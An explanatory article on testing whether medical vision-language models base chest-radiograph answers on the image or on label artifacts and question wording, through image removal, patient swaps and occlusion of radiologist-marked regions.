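# Do medical vision-language models rely on causal image features or on annotation artifacts?

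## What would it mean for a medical image model to use the right evidence?

A medical vision-language model takes a medical image and a piece of text and produces text, such as an answer to a question or a whole report. Developers build one by joining a language model, already trained on text, to an image encoder, a network that converts a picture into a form the language model can process. Some of these models are general-purpose and also handle photographs and documents, while others are specialist models trained mainly on medical images or on one kind of them. Researchers usually test these models on chest radiographs, because they are the most common imaging examination in the world and hospitals in several countries have released large collections of them.

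Researchers mostly judge these models by accuracy, the share of answers that match the dataset's labels. High accuracy is weak evidence that a model reads the scan, though readers often take it as proof. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* that a model that answers from the name of the finding in the question can score as well as one that uses the radiograph. A model that does use the image may also not do so everywhere. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist model, and found that its answers depended on the region a radiologist had marked in one dataset but not detectably in another. Interpreting such a result requires knowing what the model receives, where the labels and marks come from, and what "using the evidence" could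 mean.

### From radiograph to answer

A pleural effusion is fluid in the space between the lung and the chest wall. When the patient is upright, the fluid sinks and appears on the X-ray as a white area filling the normally sharp angle between the diaphragm and the ribs. A radiologist who answers yes to the question "Is there a pleural effusion?" can point to that area.

Lotfinia and colleagues first shrink the radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels. The model's image encoder then turns it into a sequence of image tokens, which are lists of numbers in the same format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The number of tokens depends on the model. Adding a radiograph lengthened the prompt by 66 tokens for Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, and by 578 for LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical one. MedGemma-4B, a medical model that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested, uses 256 image tokens, one for each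 cell of a 16-by-16 grid over the picture. The question and an instruction to reply with the single word Yes or No also become tokens. The language model processes all the tokens together, scores each possible next token, and outputs the one with the highest score.

Those scores carry more information than the printed answer. The answer margin is the model's score for its answer minus its score for the alternative. If Yes scores 4.0 and No scores 3.0, the margin is 1.0. If an edit to the image cuts the margin to 0.2, the printed answer is still Yes, but the edit clearly affected the model. Some of the tests therefore measure the margin.

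This arrangement does not force the model to use the image tokens. The language model has already learned strong patterns from text, including which findings are common, and these can be enough to determine the answer.

### Two meanings of "cause"

Researchers use the word "causal" for two claims, and either can be true without the other. The first is that the disease causes the appearance of the image. For example, fluid in the chest absorbs X-rays, so the lower chest looks white. The second is that this appearance causes the model's answer.

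In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) deal mostly with the disease, the image and the human annotation. To determine the direction of causation, they ask whether the annotation could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would change, so the image causes the outline. A biopsy result would not change, so the disease is the cause and the image is one of its effects. They call predicting the outline a causal task (from cause to effect) and predicting the biopsy result an anticausal one (from effect to cause).

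Labels taken from radiology reports don't fit either description neatly. Erasing the white area from the effusion film might well change the report, although the patient would still have the effusion. But the radiologist may also have known about blood tests or earlier diagnoses, and Castro and colleagues note that such information can matter more to the report than the findings in the image.

The tests in the following sections examine the other claim, about the model. They keep the question fixed, change the image and compare the model's answers. If changing the evidence for the finding changes the answer, the answer has causal grounding. Most writing on causality in medical imaging takes up a broader question. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 82 studies that look for relationships between disease and image that hold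 from one hospital to another. It also notes that the field still evaluates its models mainly with predictive scores such as accuracy, which do not directly measure what happens under an intervention.

### Where the labels and marks come from

No one has enough radiologists to label several hundred thousand radiographs by hand, so the largest datasets take their labels from the reports radiologists wrote during ordinary care. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduces a program that does this for Stanford's radiographs. It finds phrases that mention any of 14 observations, classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per observation. For example, "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" yields a negative label for both. If the report does not mention an observation, its label stays blank.

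Each stage can leave an annotation artifact, a pattern that comes from how people labelled, marked or wrote questions about a dataset and that predicts the answer without evidence of the disease. The Stanford program reads only the impression, the short summary section of a report. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, 2019) also used the impression to label MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, whenever a report had one, which was the case for 83.2% of reports. A small effusion that the radiologist described in the body of the report but left out of the impression therefore gets no label.

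When a report doesn't mention a finding, someone has to decide whether to count the finding as absent. In Irvin and colleagues' training-set table, the positive, uncertain and negative shares for effusion add up to 100%, so they evidently count an unmentioned effusion as absent. Johnson and colleagues count reports that don't mention a finding separately, and roughly six in ten MIMIC-CXR studies have no effusion label.

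The programs also make mistakes, especially when the film was hard to read and the radiologist who wrote the report was unsure. Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist label 687 reports by hand and scored two labelling programs with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a program's detections are correct with how many of the true cases it finds. For effusion, the programs scored 0.97 for detecting a mention and 0.92 to 0.94 for detecting a denial, but only 0.51 to 0.58 for detecting uncertainty, on 18 cases.

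Marking findings on an image requires a radiologist. In VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset, 17 radiologists with at least eight years of experience drew rectangles around 22 kinds of finding. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *VinDr-CXR*, had three of them mark each training image independently and without clinical information. For the test images, two more experienced colleagues reviewed the three sets of marks and settled the disagreements. For PadChest-GR, the box-annotated part of the Spanish collection PadChest, radiologists removed low-quality studies and then drew boxes and assigned categories, according to *Step-CoT* (2026), while the text comes from sentences in existing reports. MS-CXR adds boxes to MIMIC-CXR images and ties each one to a phrase, as *AlphaRAD* (2026) describes. CheXlocalize has pixel-level outlines instead of rectangles.

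A dataset's annotation style consists of which findings it names, who marks them, how many boxes they draw, and how tightly they draw them. A rectangular box always includes some normal tissue, and a finding spread over both lungs has no obvious box. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists rated 120 MS-CXR boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the finding's main location, and the other only 47. They accepted every box around an enlarged heart and almost none around edema, which is fluid in the lung tissue. MS-CXR and PadChest-GR have boxes only where the finding is present, so a test that hides a box starts from a case where the correct answer is Yes.

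The table lists the datasets used in later sections. The numbers for the full PadChest dataset come from *PadChest* (2019) and from Nguyen and colleagues, and the numbers for its box-annotated part come from *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026).

| Dataset | Country | Size | Source of labels | Who drew the marks, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | United States (Boston) | 377,110 images | Two rule-based programs applied to reports; 14 labels | No marks |
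| MS-CXR | United States (part of MIMIC-CXR) | 452 boxes in the test by Lotfinia and colleagues | Phrases for eight findings | Radiologists; boxes, each tied to a phrase |
| CheXpert | United States (Stanford) | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | Rule-based program applied to reports; 14 labels. Radiologists labelled the validation and test sets | No marks |
| CheXlocalize | United States (CheXpert validation and test images) | 643 cases, ten findings, in the validation part | CheXpert | Radiologists; pixel-level outlines |
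| PadChest | Spain (Alicante) | 168,861 images, 109,931 studies | Radiologists for 27%, a language-processing program for the rest | No boxes; named body regions for the hand-labelled part |
| PadChest-GR | Spain (part of PadChest) | 4,555 studies, 4,459 patients | Report sentences with finding labels | Radiologists; boxes for positive findings, up to two independent sets |
| VinDr-CXR | Vietnam | 18,000 images | 17 radiologists; 28 labels | The same radiologists; boxes for 22 findings, three readers per training image and a consensus of five for test images |

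### When the same film gets a different label

A model that learns from one of these datasets and takes its test on another meets what Castro and colleagues call dataset shift: images and labels go together differently in the two places. They sort the shifts by what has changed. Acquisition shift comes from a different scanner or protocol, so that the same anatomy yields a different picture. In prevalence shift the disease is more or less common. Annotation shift is a change in the labelling itself: the same image would tend to get a different label in each place. With X for the image and Y for the label, the condition is

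P_train(Y | X) ≠ P_test(Y | X).

Suppose that ten films show the same slight filling-in of the angle above the diaphragm. Radiologists at one hospital report a small effusion in eight of them. Radiologists at another hospital report an effusion in only three, because their custom is to write "pleural thickening" unless the fluid is obvious. A model trained at the first hospital that answers Yes to all ten matches eight of the first hospital's labels and three of the second's. Its accuracy differs only because the labeling conventions differ, since the pixels and the way the model depends on them are the same.

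Castro and colleagues see no general correction for differences in annotation conventions. Without assumptions about how the conventions differ, someone may have to relabel part of the data. They also point out that a model trained on outlines learns to reproduce a particular annotation process rather than the true anatomy. Conventions also affect tests that hide the marked region, because a tight box and a loose one remove different parts of the image.

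Annotation shift is hard to isolate in real data. Abdelsamea and colleagues list this as an open problem because imaging protocols, annotation practices and the mix of diseases all change together. A model that behaves differently on two datasets may be reacting to any of them. For example, VinDr-CXR contains only back-to-front films of adults from two hospitals, and about two thirds of its test images show no finding, while MIMIC-CXR comes from patients admitted through an emergency department and includes side views.

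### Right answers that do not rest on the disease

If the model answers Yes to the effusion question and that matches the label, at least four things other than the white area could explain the answer.

A model may be able to answer many yes/no questions correctly just from the name of the finding in the question. Radiologists seldom write that atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, is absent. The MIMIC-CXR training studies have 45,088 positive labels for it and 937 negative ones. Pneumothorax, air between the lung and chest wall, is more often labelled negative, with 9,317 positive and 42,335 negative labels, presumably because ruling it out is routine. If someone drew questions in proportion to these labels, the right answer would be Yes for 98% of the atelectasis questions, 66% of the effusion questions and 18% of the pneumothorax questions.

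A model may use a cue from acquisition or treatment in place of the disease itself. One sample report in Johnson and colleagues describes fluid around the right lung and a catheter in the pleural space. The catheter is easier to spot on the film than a small effusion. In a sense the disease caused the catheter's shadow too, since it led a doctor to place the catheter, but a model that relies on this cue will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Other cues have even less to do with the patient's lungs. Some MIMIC-CXR images carry burned-in text that names the hospital unit, such as "MICU" for medical intensive care, where one would expect sicker patients. Abdelsamea and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia detector that relies on device markers, and earlier image-only classifiers did pick up scanner artifacts of this sort.

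The labelling convention can also make an answer correct. Lotfinia and colleagues drew their MIMIC-CXR questions from a label list that had no images with edema marked absent, so they took all 50 of their "absent" edema cases from studies with an uncertain label. A model that answers No in these cases gets credit even though the report was inconclusive. Excluding these cases and 28 similar ones for another finding changed their main accuracy and image-swap results by at most 2.8 percentage points. A convention may matter much more elsewhere, particularly for a model trained on the same hospital's labels, which can learn the threshold its radiologists use for a small effusion.

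A model can also be right by chance because it gives a default answer. LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes to every question that it answered under the standard prompt, so it was correct whenever the finding was present, including on every effusion. Its answers did not depend even on which finding the question named, as they would if it were answering from the wording.

### Balanced accuracy

When one answer is more common than the other, a model can raise its plain accuracy by defaulting to the common answer. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging sensitivity, the share of finding-present cases that the model answers with Yes, and specificity, the share of finding-absent cases that it answers with No.

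A model that gives the same answer to every yes-or-no question has a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 50%, whatever the mix of cases. If 80 of 100 radiographs show an effusion, a model that always answers Yes has an accuracy of 80%, but its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A model that is right on 60 of the 80 radiographs with an effusion and 15 of the 20 without has a lower accuracy, 75%, but a higher balanced accuracy, also 75%. On the finding-presence questions of Lotfinia and colleagues, LLaVA-Med-7B had an accuracy of 59.7% and a balanced accuracy of 50.0%.

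A model can score high on balanced accuracy without using the image if different findings are pooled. On the pooled atelectasis and pneumothorax labels from MIMIC-CXR, a rule that always answers Yes for atelectasis and No for pneumothorax has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 98%, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 90%. Balancing protects against answers based on the question's wording only if it holds within each finding. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for their MIMIC-CXR questions by drawing 50 present and 50 absent cases per finding. In their MS-CXR questions every finding is present, so specificity and balanced accuracy cannot be computed.

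Balancing doesn't help with the drainage catheter either. A model that answers Yes whenever it detects a drain will score above 50%, because drains are more common in patients with effusions. Researchers have to change the image to distinguish this model from one that detects the fluid.

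## Do the answers depend on the radiograph at all?

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with and without images on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case history with one or more images. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 80.9% on the NEJM questions with the images and 67.6% without them. On the JAMA questions, it scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them. A good case history often reveals the diagnosis, so these scores depend on the questions at least as much as on the model.

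To get around this, Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. Many are little more than requests for the diagnosis. Guessing among the five options gives 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the image and 66.3% with it. Its above-chance score without the image seems to have come from the options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5 fell to 20.0% without the image and rose to 90.9% with it. The model may have seen these published questions in training or learned which diagnosis in a typical list tends to be correct.

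GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored only 3.4% on the same 175 questions without images, because it usually refused to answer. A score without the image depends heavily on whether the model guesses and what it guesses, so the low score is not good evidence that GPT-4o relies on the image far more than GPT-5 does.

### A control that never receives an image

Yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs are even easier to answer by guessing. Lotfinia and colleagues examined this by auditing eight systems with publicly available weights between May and September 2026. In the current version of their paper, both radiologists were more accurate than every system on a balanced set of 200 cases. A summary of an earlier version, from June 2026, appears to report instead that image-using models reach the level of radiologists.

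The audit has 2,548 questions about radiographs from 1,608 patients, in three blocks:

- 452 questions from MS-CXR, each about a finding that a radiologist marked with a box. The correct answer is always Yes.
- 1,400 questions from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 13 labels (12 findings and support devices such as tubes), the block has 50 cases with the label present and 50 with it absent. Another 100 questions ask whether a normal study shows any acute abnormality.
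- 696 questions that ask whether a sentence from a report describes the radiograph. They come from ReXErr, a dataset of report sentences with deliberately inserted errors, and 576 of the sentences contain one.

Five of the eight systems receive both the radiograph and the question. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B are general-purpose models, while MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B are medical ones. Two more are text-only controls, which receive the question but no image. MedGemma-27B-text is a medical vision-language model that the researchers ran without images, and DeepSeek-R1-7B is a general language model. The eighth system uses an image encoder called RAD-DINO and a simple classifier for each finding, with no language model. It answers the 1,852 questions about whether a finding is present.

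The text-only control, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3% on the questions it answered. Three of the multimodal models scored higher, led by Gemma-4-26B at 68.8%. Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%) and LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) scored lower, although both received the radiograph. The 55.3% somewhat overstates the control's performance because it excludes 251 sentence questions that the control declined to answer, requesting the image instead. Counting every refusal as an error lowers its score to 49.8%, which is still above those two models.

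On the MS-CXR block the control scored 91.8%, higher than any of the multimodal systems that turned out to use the image. Every finding in that block is present, so always answering Yes would score 100%. The control nearly did this, answering Yes to 92.6% of the questions about the presence of a finding. On the MIMIC-CXR block, where the finding is present in 650 of the 1,400 questions, the control scored 46.4%, the same as always answering Yes and lower than the 53.6% from always answering No.

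Balanced accuracy corrects this misleading impression because any constant answer scores 50% on it. The control scored 49.4% on the finding-presence questions. A score near 50% was almost inevitable because the control receives the same words about pneumonia whether or not the patient has it, and so gives the same answer. Any accuracy it gains when the finding is present is offset by errors when the finding is absent.

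### After removal, the default answer remains

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested the systems that normally receive a radiograph without one, sending the question with no image, a fixed image of random noise, or a photograph of a cat. When given the noise or the cat, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered No to every finding-presence question they answered. Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, and its responses to the cat usually included the objection that there was no chest.

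"No" is a sensible answer to "Is pneumonia present?" when the picture is a cat, which makes the change in accuracy almost useless as a measure of image use. With the original radiographs, Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered 325 of the 452 MS-CXR questions and 825 of the 1,400 MIMIC-CXR questions. If it switched to answering "No" every time, it would score 0% on MS-CXR and 53.6% on MIMIC-CXR, so the same behaviour would lower its accuracy by 72 percentage points on MS-CXR and 5 on MIMIC-CXR. Someone who used only one of these sets could conclude that the model hardly needs the image (from MIMIC-CXR) or that it needs the image for everything (from MS-CXR).

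The default also depends on how the image is removed. With no image at all, Qwen3-VL-32B answered Yes to 30.5% of the finding-presence questions instead of none, and it reproduced 64.3% of its originally correct answers. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, found a similar sensitivity in an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. It scored 56.5% with the real images, 43.5% with a plain gray picture and 34.5% with no picture. A version trained further on medical image questions scored 58.8% with the real images and 54.8% with none. This version lost 10 points, falling to 48.8%, when Zafar and colleagues cut the images into small squares and shuffled them, so its 4-point loss without an image doesn't show that it barely uses its input.

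A model can thus score low without the radiograph because it is cautious, or high because its default answer happens to match the labels. Neither score shows whether a correct answer given with the radiograph depended on it.

### Swapping in another patient's radiograph

An image swap avoids the problem by always giving the model a chest radiograph. Lotfinia and colleagues keep the question fixed and replace the patient's radiograph with another patient's. In a same-label swap, both patients have the same label for the finding in the question (both have a pneumothorax, for example), so the correct answer stays the same. In an opposite-label swap, the labels differ and the correct answer reverses.

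They then look only at the questions that a model got right with the original radiograph and compute three percentages. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of those correct answers that stay the same under the same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change under the opposite-label swap. The swap specificity premium (SSP) is the difference between the changes under the two swaps:

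SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR).

MedGemma-1.5-4B answered 1,249 finding-presence questions correctly. It changed 53.5% of those answers when the label changed, but it also changed 23.9% (keeping 76.1%) under the same-label swap, when the correct answer stayed the same. The 53.5% alone therefore overstates the evidence that the model uses the image. Its premium, the difference between the two change rates, is 29.6 points.

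The subtraction is needed because an unreliable model changes its answers whenever the image changes. A model that answers at random, with even odds, has an OFR of about 50%, close to MedGemma-1.5-4B's, and a UAR of about 50%. A model that always gives the same answer has an OFR of 0% and a UAR of 100%. The premium is zero in both cases.

The premium can also be read as a measure of accuracy. An unchanged answer under the same-label swap is correct for the new radiograph, and so is a changed answer under the opposite-label swap. Each question has one replacement radiograph with the finding and one without it, so UAR and OFR add up to the model's sensitivity plus its specificity on the replacements, and the premium is that sum minus 100. For MedGemma-1.5-4B the sum is 129.6, which means a balanced accuracy of 64.8% on the replacements. Because each question is paired with both kinds of radiograph,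 its wording can't raise this number, even if the original benchmark is badly unbalanced.

### Three kinds of behaviour

Lotfinia and colleagues classify the systems by a rule they fixed before running the opposite-label swap. They count a system as using the image if its premium is positive and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. They count it as ignoring the image if no correct answer changes under either swap, and as unstable otherwise. In the table, the accuracy column covers every question a system answered, which for RAD-DINO means only the finding-presence questions. The other columns cover only finding-presence questions for all systems. All values are percentages or percentage points.

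| System | Receives | Accuracy | UAR | OFR | SSP | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO with classifiers | Image only | 72.2 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and question | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and question | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and question | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses the image |
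| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and question | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and question | 47.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 55.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 40.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |

(Gemma-4-26B's premium is slightly lower than its two rates imply, because it declined some questions under one swap and not the other.)

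The two text-only controls are in the last group because they receive no images. LLaVA-Med-7B is also in that group, even though its image encoder processed every radiograph, because none of the replacements changed any of its correct answers.

Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the replacement radiograph had the opposite label and 13.6% when it had the same label, so the image had some effect on its answers but the finding apparently had none. It also answered Yes to only 8.4% of the finding-presence questions, and this tendency to answer No affects its plain accuracy on the swaps. It was right on 59.6% of the opposite-label replacements, about the same as the weakest image-using system at 59.9%. But the opposite-label swap changes 1,102 of the 1,852 questions from finding-present to finding-absent, so a model that always answers No would be right on 59.5%.

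These groups are based on the printed answers, but a model's probability of Yes can shift slightly without changing its answer. Lotfinia and colleagues compared pairs of cases that ask about the same finding, one with the finding and one without, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability of Yes to the case with the finding. Chance is 50%. The image-using systems did this for 66.1 to 76.3% of the pairs, Mistral-Small-4-119B for 56.9% and LLaVA-Med-7B for 52.7%. Mistral's probabilities may therefore reflect the finding slightly, but not enough to change its answers. There is very little evidence of this for LLaVA-Med-7B.

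Both results also come from particular copies of the models and one prompt wording. The researchers ran a compressed 4-bit release of Mistral-Small-4-119B and a converted release of LLaVA-Med-7B, and compared neither with the original implementation. When they shortened the question and dropped the instruction to reply with a single word, the parsing program found an answer in only 1.5% of LLaVA-Med-7B's replies to the MS-CXR questions. All of these answers were No, taken from sentences like "The chest No. is a reference number". The researchers did not repeat the swaps with the shorter wording, so LLaVA-Med-7B's constant Yes may well be specific to the standard prompt.

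### Image use is partial, and it depends on the finding

The four image-using systems kept between 40 and 52% of their originally correct answers when the new radiograph had the opposite label. I think the unchanged answers reflect a mix of two failures and did not all come from the question alone.

 

A model may rely on how common a finding is, or it may misread the new radiograph. RAD-DINO takes no question text, yet it kept 40.5% of its correct answers. Each of its classifiers can still learn how common its finding is.

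The effect of swapping images varied widely between findings. On pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the image-using systems changed 66.7 to 91.6% of their correct answers under the opposite-label swap. On atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2.3 to 5.7%, yet all four answered at least 33 of the 35 atelectasis questions in the MS-CXR block correctly. This pattern would be expected if the systems answered Yes almost automatically to a finding that radiologists rarely report as absent. In an evaluation limited to cases where the finding is present, atelectasis would appear to be among these models' best findings.

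Lotfinia and colleagues also measured how much the image adds on 1,976 questions that can't be answered without it: the MIMIC-CXR block, the report sentences with an error that only the radiograph can reveal, and the error-free sentences. They compared each system's balanced accuracy with that of MedGemma-27B-text on the questions that both answered. RAD-DINO scored 16.5 points higher, Gemma-4-26B 10.4, Qwen3-VL-32B 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5-4B 4.6. All the differences are statistically significant, but they are small for systems meant to answer from the image. In an equivalence test, the advantage was below 10 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B.

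The report sentences contributed little to it. On these sentences, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B beat the control by about 29 points in plain accuracy but by less than 1 point in balanced accuracy, which is not significant. Most of the sentences contain an error, so a model that tends to answer No gains plain accuracy without using the radiograph.

RAD-DINO outperformed every multimodal model on the same 224-by-224-pixel radiographs, despite being much smaller (about 0.09 billion parameters). The shrunken images evidently contain more usable information than the larger models extracted. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers trained RAD-DINO's classifiers on labels from the same hospital, which lets them learn its labelling habits. RAD-DINO had also trained on some of the test radiographs, but memorization doesn't seem to explain its lead. On the MIMIC-CXR block, its balanced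 accuracy was lower on the radiographs it had trained on (61.9%) than on the others (66.9%).

### What else changes when the patient changes

Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement radiographs only on the label in question, so the other findings, the devices and the way the hospital took the image can also differ. For the patient with a pleural effusion and a drainage catheter, an opposite-label swap substitutes a radiograph of a patient who has no effusion and probably no catheter. A model that relies on catheters will change its answer from Yes to No and get a positive premium, just as a model that relies on fluid would.

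The researchers could check one such companion, the direction of the X-ray beam. Films taken from front to back mostly come from portable machines used at the bedside of sicker patients, so the view alone gives some information about disease. On the 680 questions where both replacements had the same view as the original, the premiums of the image-using systems ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 points, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all the questions. Every system stayed in its group. The premiums may be lower because the view accounted for part of the effect, but the 680 questions may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as the mix of findings.

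A positive premium therefore shows that the answers depend on something in the radiograph that correlates with the label. Testing whether that something is the finding itself requires changing less of the image, such as by hiding only the marked region or editing a radiograph so that only the finding differs.

### Paired and substituted images in other benchmarks

Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *MediConfusion*, on the same idea of asking one question about two images that have different answers. They looked for pairs of radiology images that BiomedCLIP, a medical image encoder, represents as nearly identical but DINOv2, a general image encoder, represents as clearly different. GPT-4 then used the two captions to write a question with two answer options, one correct for each image. A radiologist revised the questions and rejected the poor ones, which left 352 questions,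 or 176 pairs, from nine areas of medicine.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that gives the same answer to both images is right on exactly one of them, so it scores 0% on pairs even though its accuracy on single questions is 50%. In Sepehri and colleagues' results table, twelve of the thirteen models scored below 25%, including OpenAI's o1 with 21.6% and GPT-4o with 18.8%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.6%, although the paper's abstract states that every model fell below random guessing.

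Scores below chance are less bad than they sound, because they arise from the models giving both images the same answer. GPT-4o did this for 75% of the pairs and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 67%. LLaVA-Med did it for at least 95.9% of the pairs under all four ways of extracting an answer that Sepehri and colleagues tried. This agrees with its behaviour in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues and makes a faulty conversion a less likely explanation for that behaviour. MediConfusion consists of pairs that an encoder had already confused, so its results overstate how often a model would mix up two ordinary images. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

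Gu and colleagues tried a substitution of this kind on 40 NEJM questions, replacing each image with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models rely on memorized links between images and answers. However, GPT-5's answers still depended on the image for at least 35% of the questions. If it had ignored the image, it would have repeated its original answers, 83.3% of which would now be wrong, so it could have scored at most 16.7% instead of 51.7%. The drop could come from memorized answers, or from new images that are harder to interpret, a possibility that Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

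Zafar and colleagues measured how much accuracy four models based on Qwen2.5-VL lost when each question's image was replaced with the most similar one in the collection that had a different recorded answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Taken at face value, these results mean that the same models depend heavily on everyday images but hardly at all on medical ones.

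The contrast may be smaller than it appears. Zafar and colleagues report only these ranges, not results for each benchmark. A model that starts at 56.5% on medical questions also has less accuracy to lose than one that starts much higher. And medical images resemble each other closely, so the most similar chest radiograph may support the original answer just as well. The replacement must have a different recorded answer, but that answer may belong to a different question. For example, a radiograph with the recorded answer "No" to a question about a fracture can still show the effusion that the original question was about. The opposite-label swap avoids this problem because both radiographs are labeled for the same finding.

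## Does hiding the marked abnormality change the answer?

An image swap replaces everything about the patient, whereas region occlusion hides only the area that a radiologist marked. The researcher then repeats the question. A model that answered Yes because of the white area above the diaphragm should now answer No, or at least give Yes a lower score.

### The test on one radiograph

Lotfinia and colleagues ran this test on the 452 MS-CXR questions in their audit, each of which comes with a radiologist's box. For a pleural effusion, the steps are:

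1. Show the original radiograph and ask whether a pleural effusion is present. Keep the case only if the model answers Yes, which is the correct answer to every MS-CXR question.
2. Turn every pixel inside the radiologist's box black and ask again.
3. Restore the radiograph, black out a rectangle of the same size somewhere else, and ask again.
4. Compare the answers.

Step 3 is a control. Radiographs don't normally contain black rectangles, and a model may change its answer just because the picture looks odd. In the main control, the rectangle sits in the corner of the image farthest from the box. (A stricter control, at a matching position in the chest, gave smaller effects in the same direction.)

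Lotfinia and colleagues kept only boxes at least 50 pixels wide and high on a 224-pixel image, so each box covers at least about 5% of the image. Their results may not carry over to small abnormalities.

### Counting the answers that change

The causal grounding rate (CGR) is the share of correct answers that change when the marked region is hidden. Irrelevant-mask stability (IS) is the share of correct answers that stay the same when the control region is hidden. The grounding specificity premium (GSP) is the difference between the changes under the two masks:

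CGR = 100 × (correct answers that change with the marked region hidden) / (all correct answers)

IS = 100 × (correct answers that stay the same with the control region hidden) / (all correct answers)

GSP = CGR − (100 − IS)

MedGemma-1.5-4B answered 373 of the 452 questions correctly. It changed 125 of those answers when the marked region was hidden, a CGR of 33.5%. It changed only 21 when the corner was hidden, keeping 94.4%. Its premium is therefore 33.5 − (100 − 94.4) = 27.9 percentage points. As in the swap test, the subtraction removes the changes that happen even when the evidence is still there.

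### Measuring the fall in the margin

The CGR doesn't count edits that lower the answer margin without changing the printed answer. For example, the margin for Yes might be 1.0 on the original film, 0.2 with the effusion hidden, and 0.9 with a control region hidden. This case adds nothing to the CGR, even though hiding the effusion removed most of the margin.

Sadanandan and Behzadan measured the margin directly when they tested CheXagent. They compared the fall after hiding the radiologist's box with the fall after hiding a random region of the same size:

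effect = (m_original − m_marked) − (m_original − m_control) = m_control − m_marked

In the example, the effect is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The original margin cancels out, so the effect is how much lower the margin is with the finding hidden than with something else hidden. An effect of zero means the marked region mattered no more than any other region of its size.

The margin detects small effects that the CGR does not, but it is harder to interpret. Models score answers on different scales, so an effect of 0.7 may be large for one model and trivial for another. A fall in the margin may also leave the answer a doctor would see unchanged. The CGR's weakness is that it depends on how close each answer already was to changing.

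### Results for the eight systems

Hiding the marked region changed fewer than half of the correct answers from the four systems that passed the swap test (the first four rows of the table). Values are percentages, except the premium, which is in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval.

| System | Correct answers | CGR | IS (corner) | GSP (corner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 373 | 33.5 | 94.4 | 27.9 (23.2 to 33.3) |
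| Gemma-4-26B | 352 | 29.8 | 97.0 | 27.0 (22.2 to 31.8) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 325 | 17.5 | 90.2 | 7.7 (3.0 to 12.4) |
| RAD-DINO with classifiers | 430 | 6.3 | 99.1 | 5.3 (3.1 to 7.9) |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 25 | 40.0 | 56.0 | −4.0 (−20.9 to 13.0) |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 447 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 415 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 141 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

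Mistral-Small-4-119B has the highest CGR, but this means very little. It rarely answers Yes, so it had only 25 correct answers to test. It changed 10 of them when the finding was hidden and 11 when the corner was hidden.

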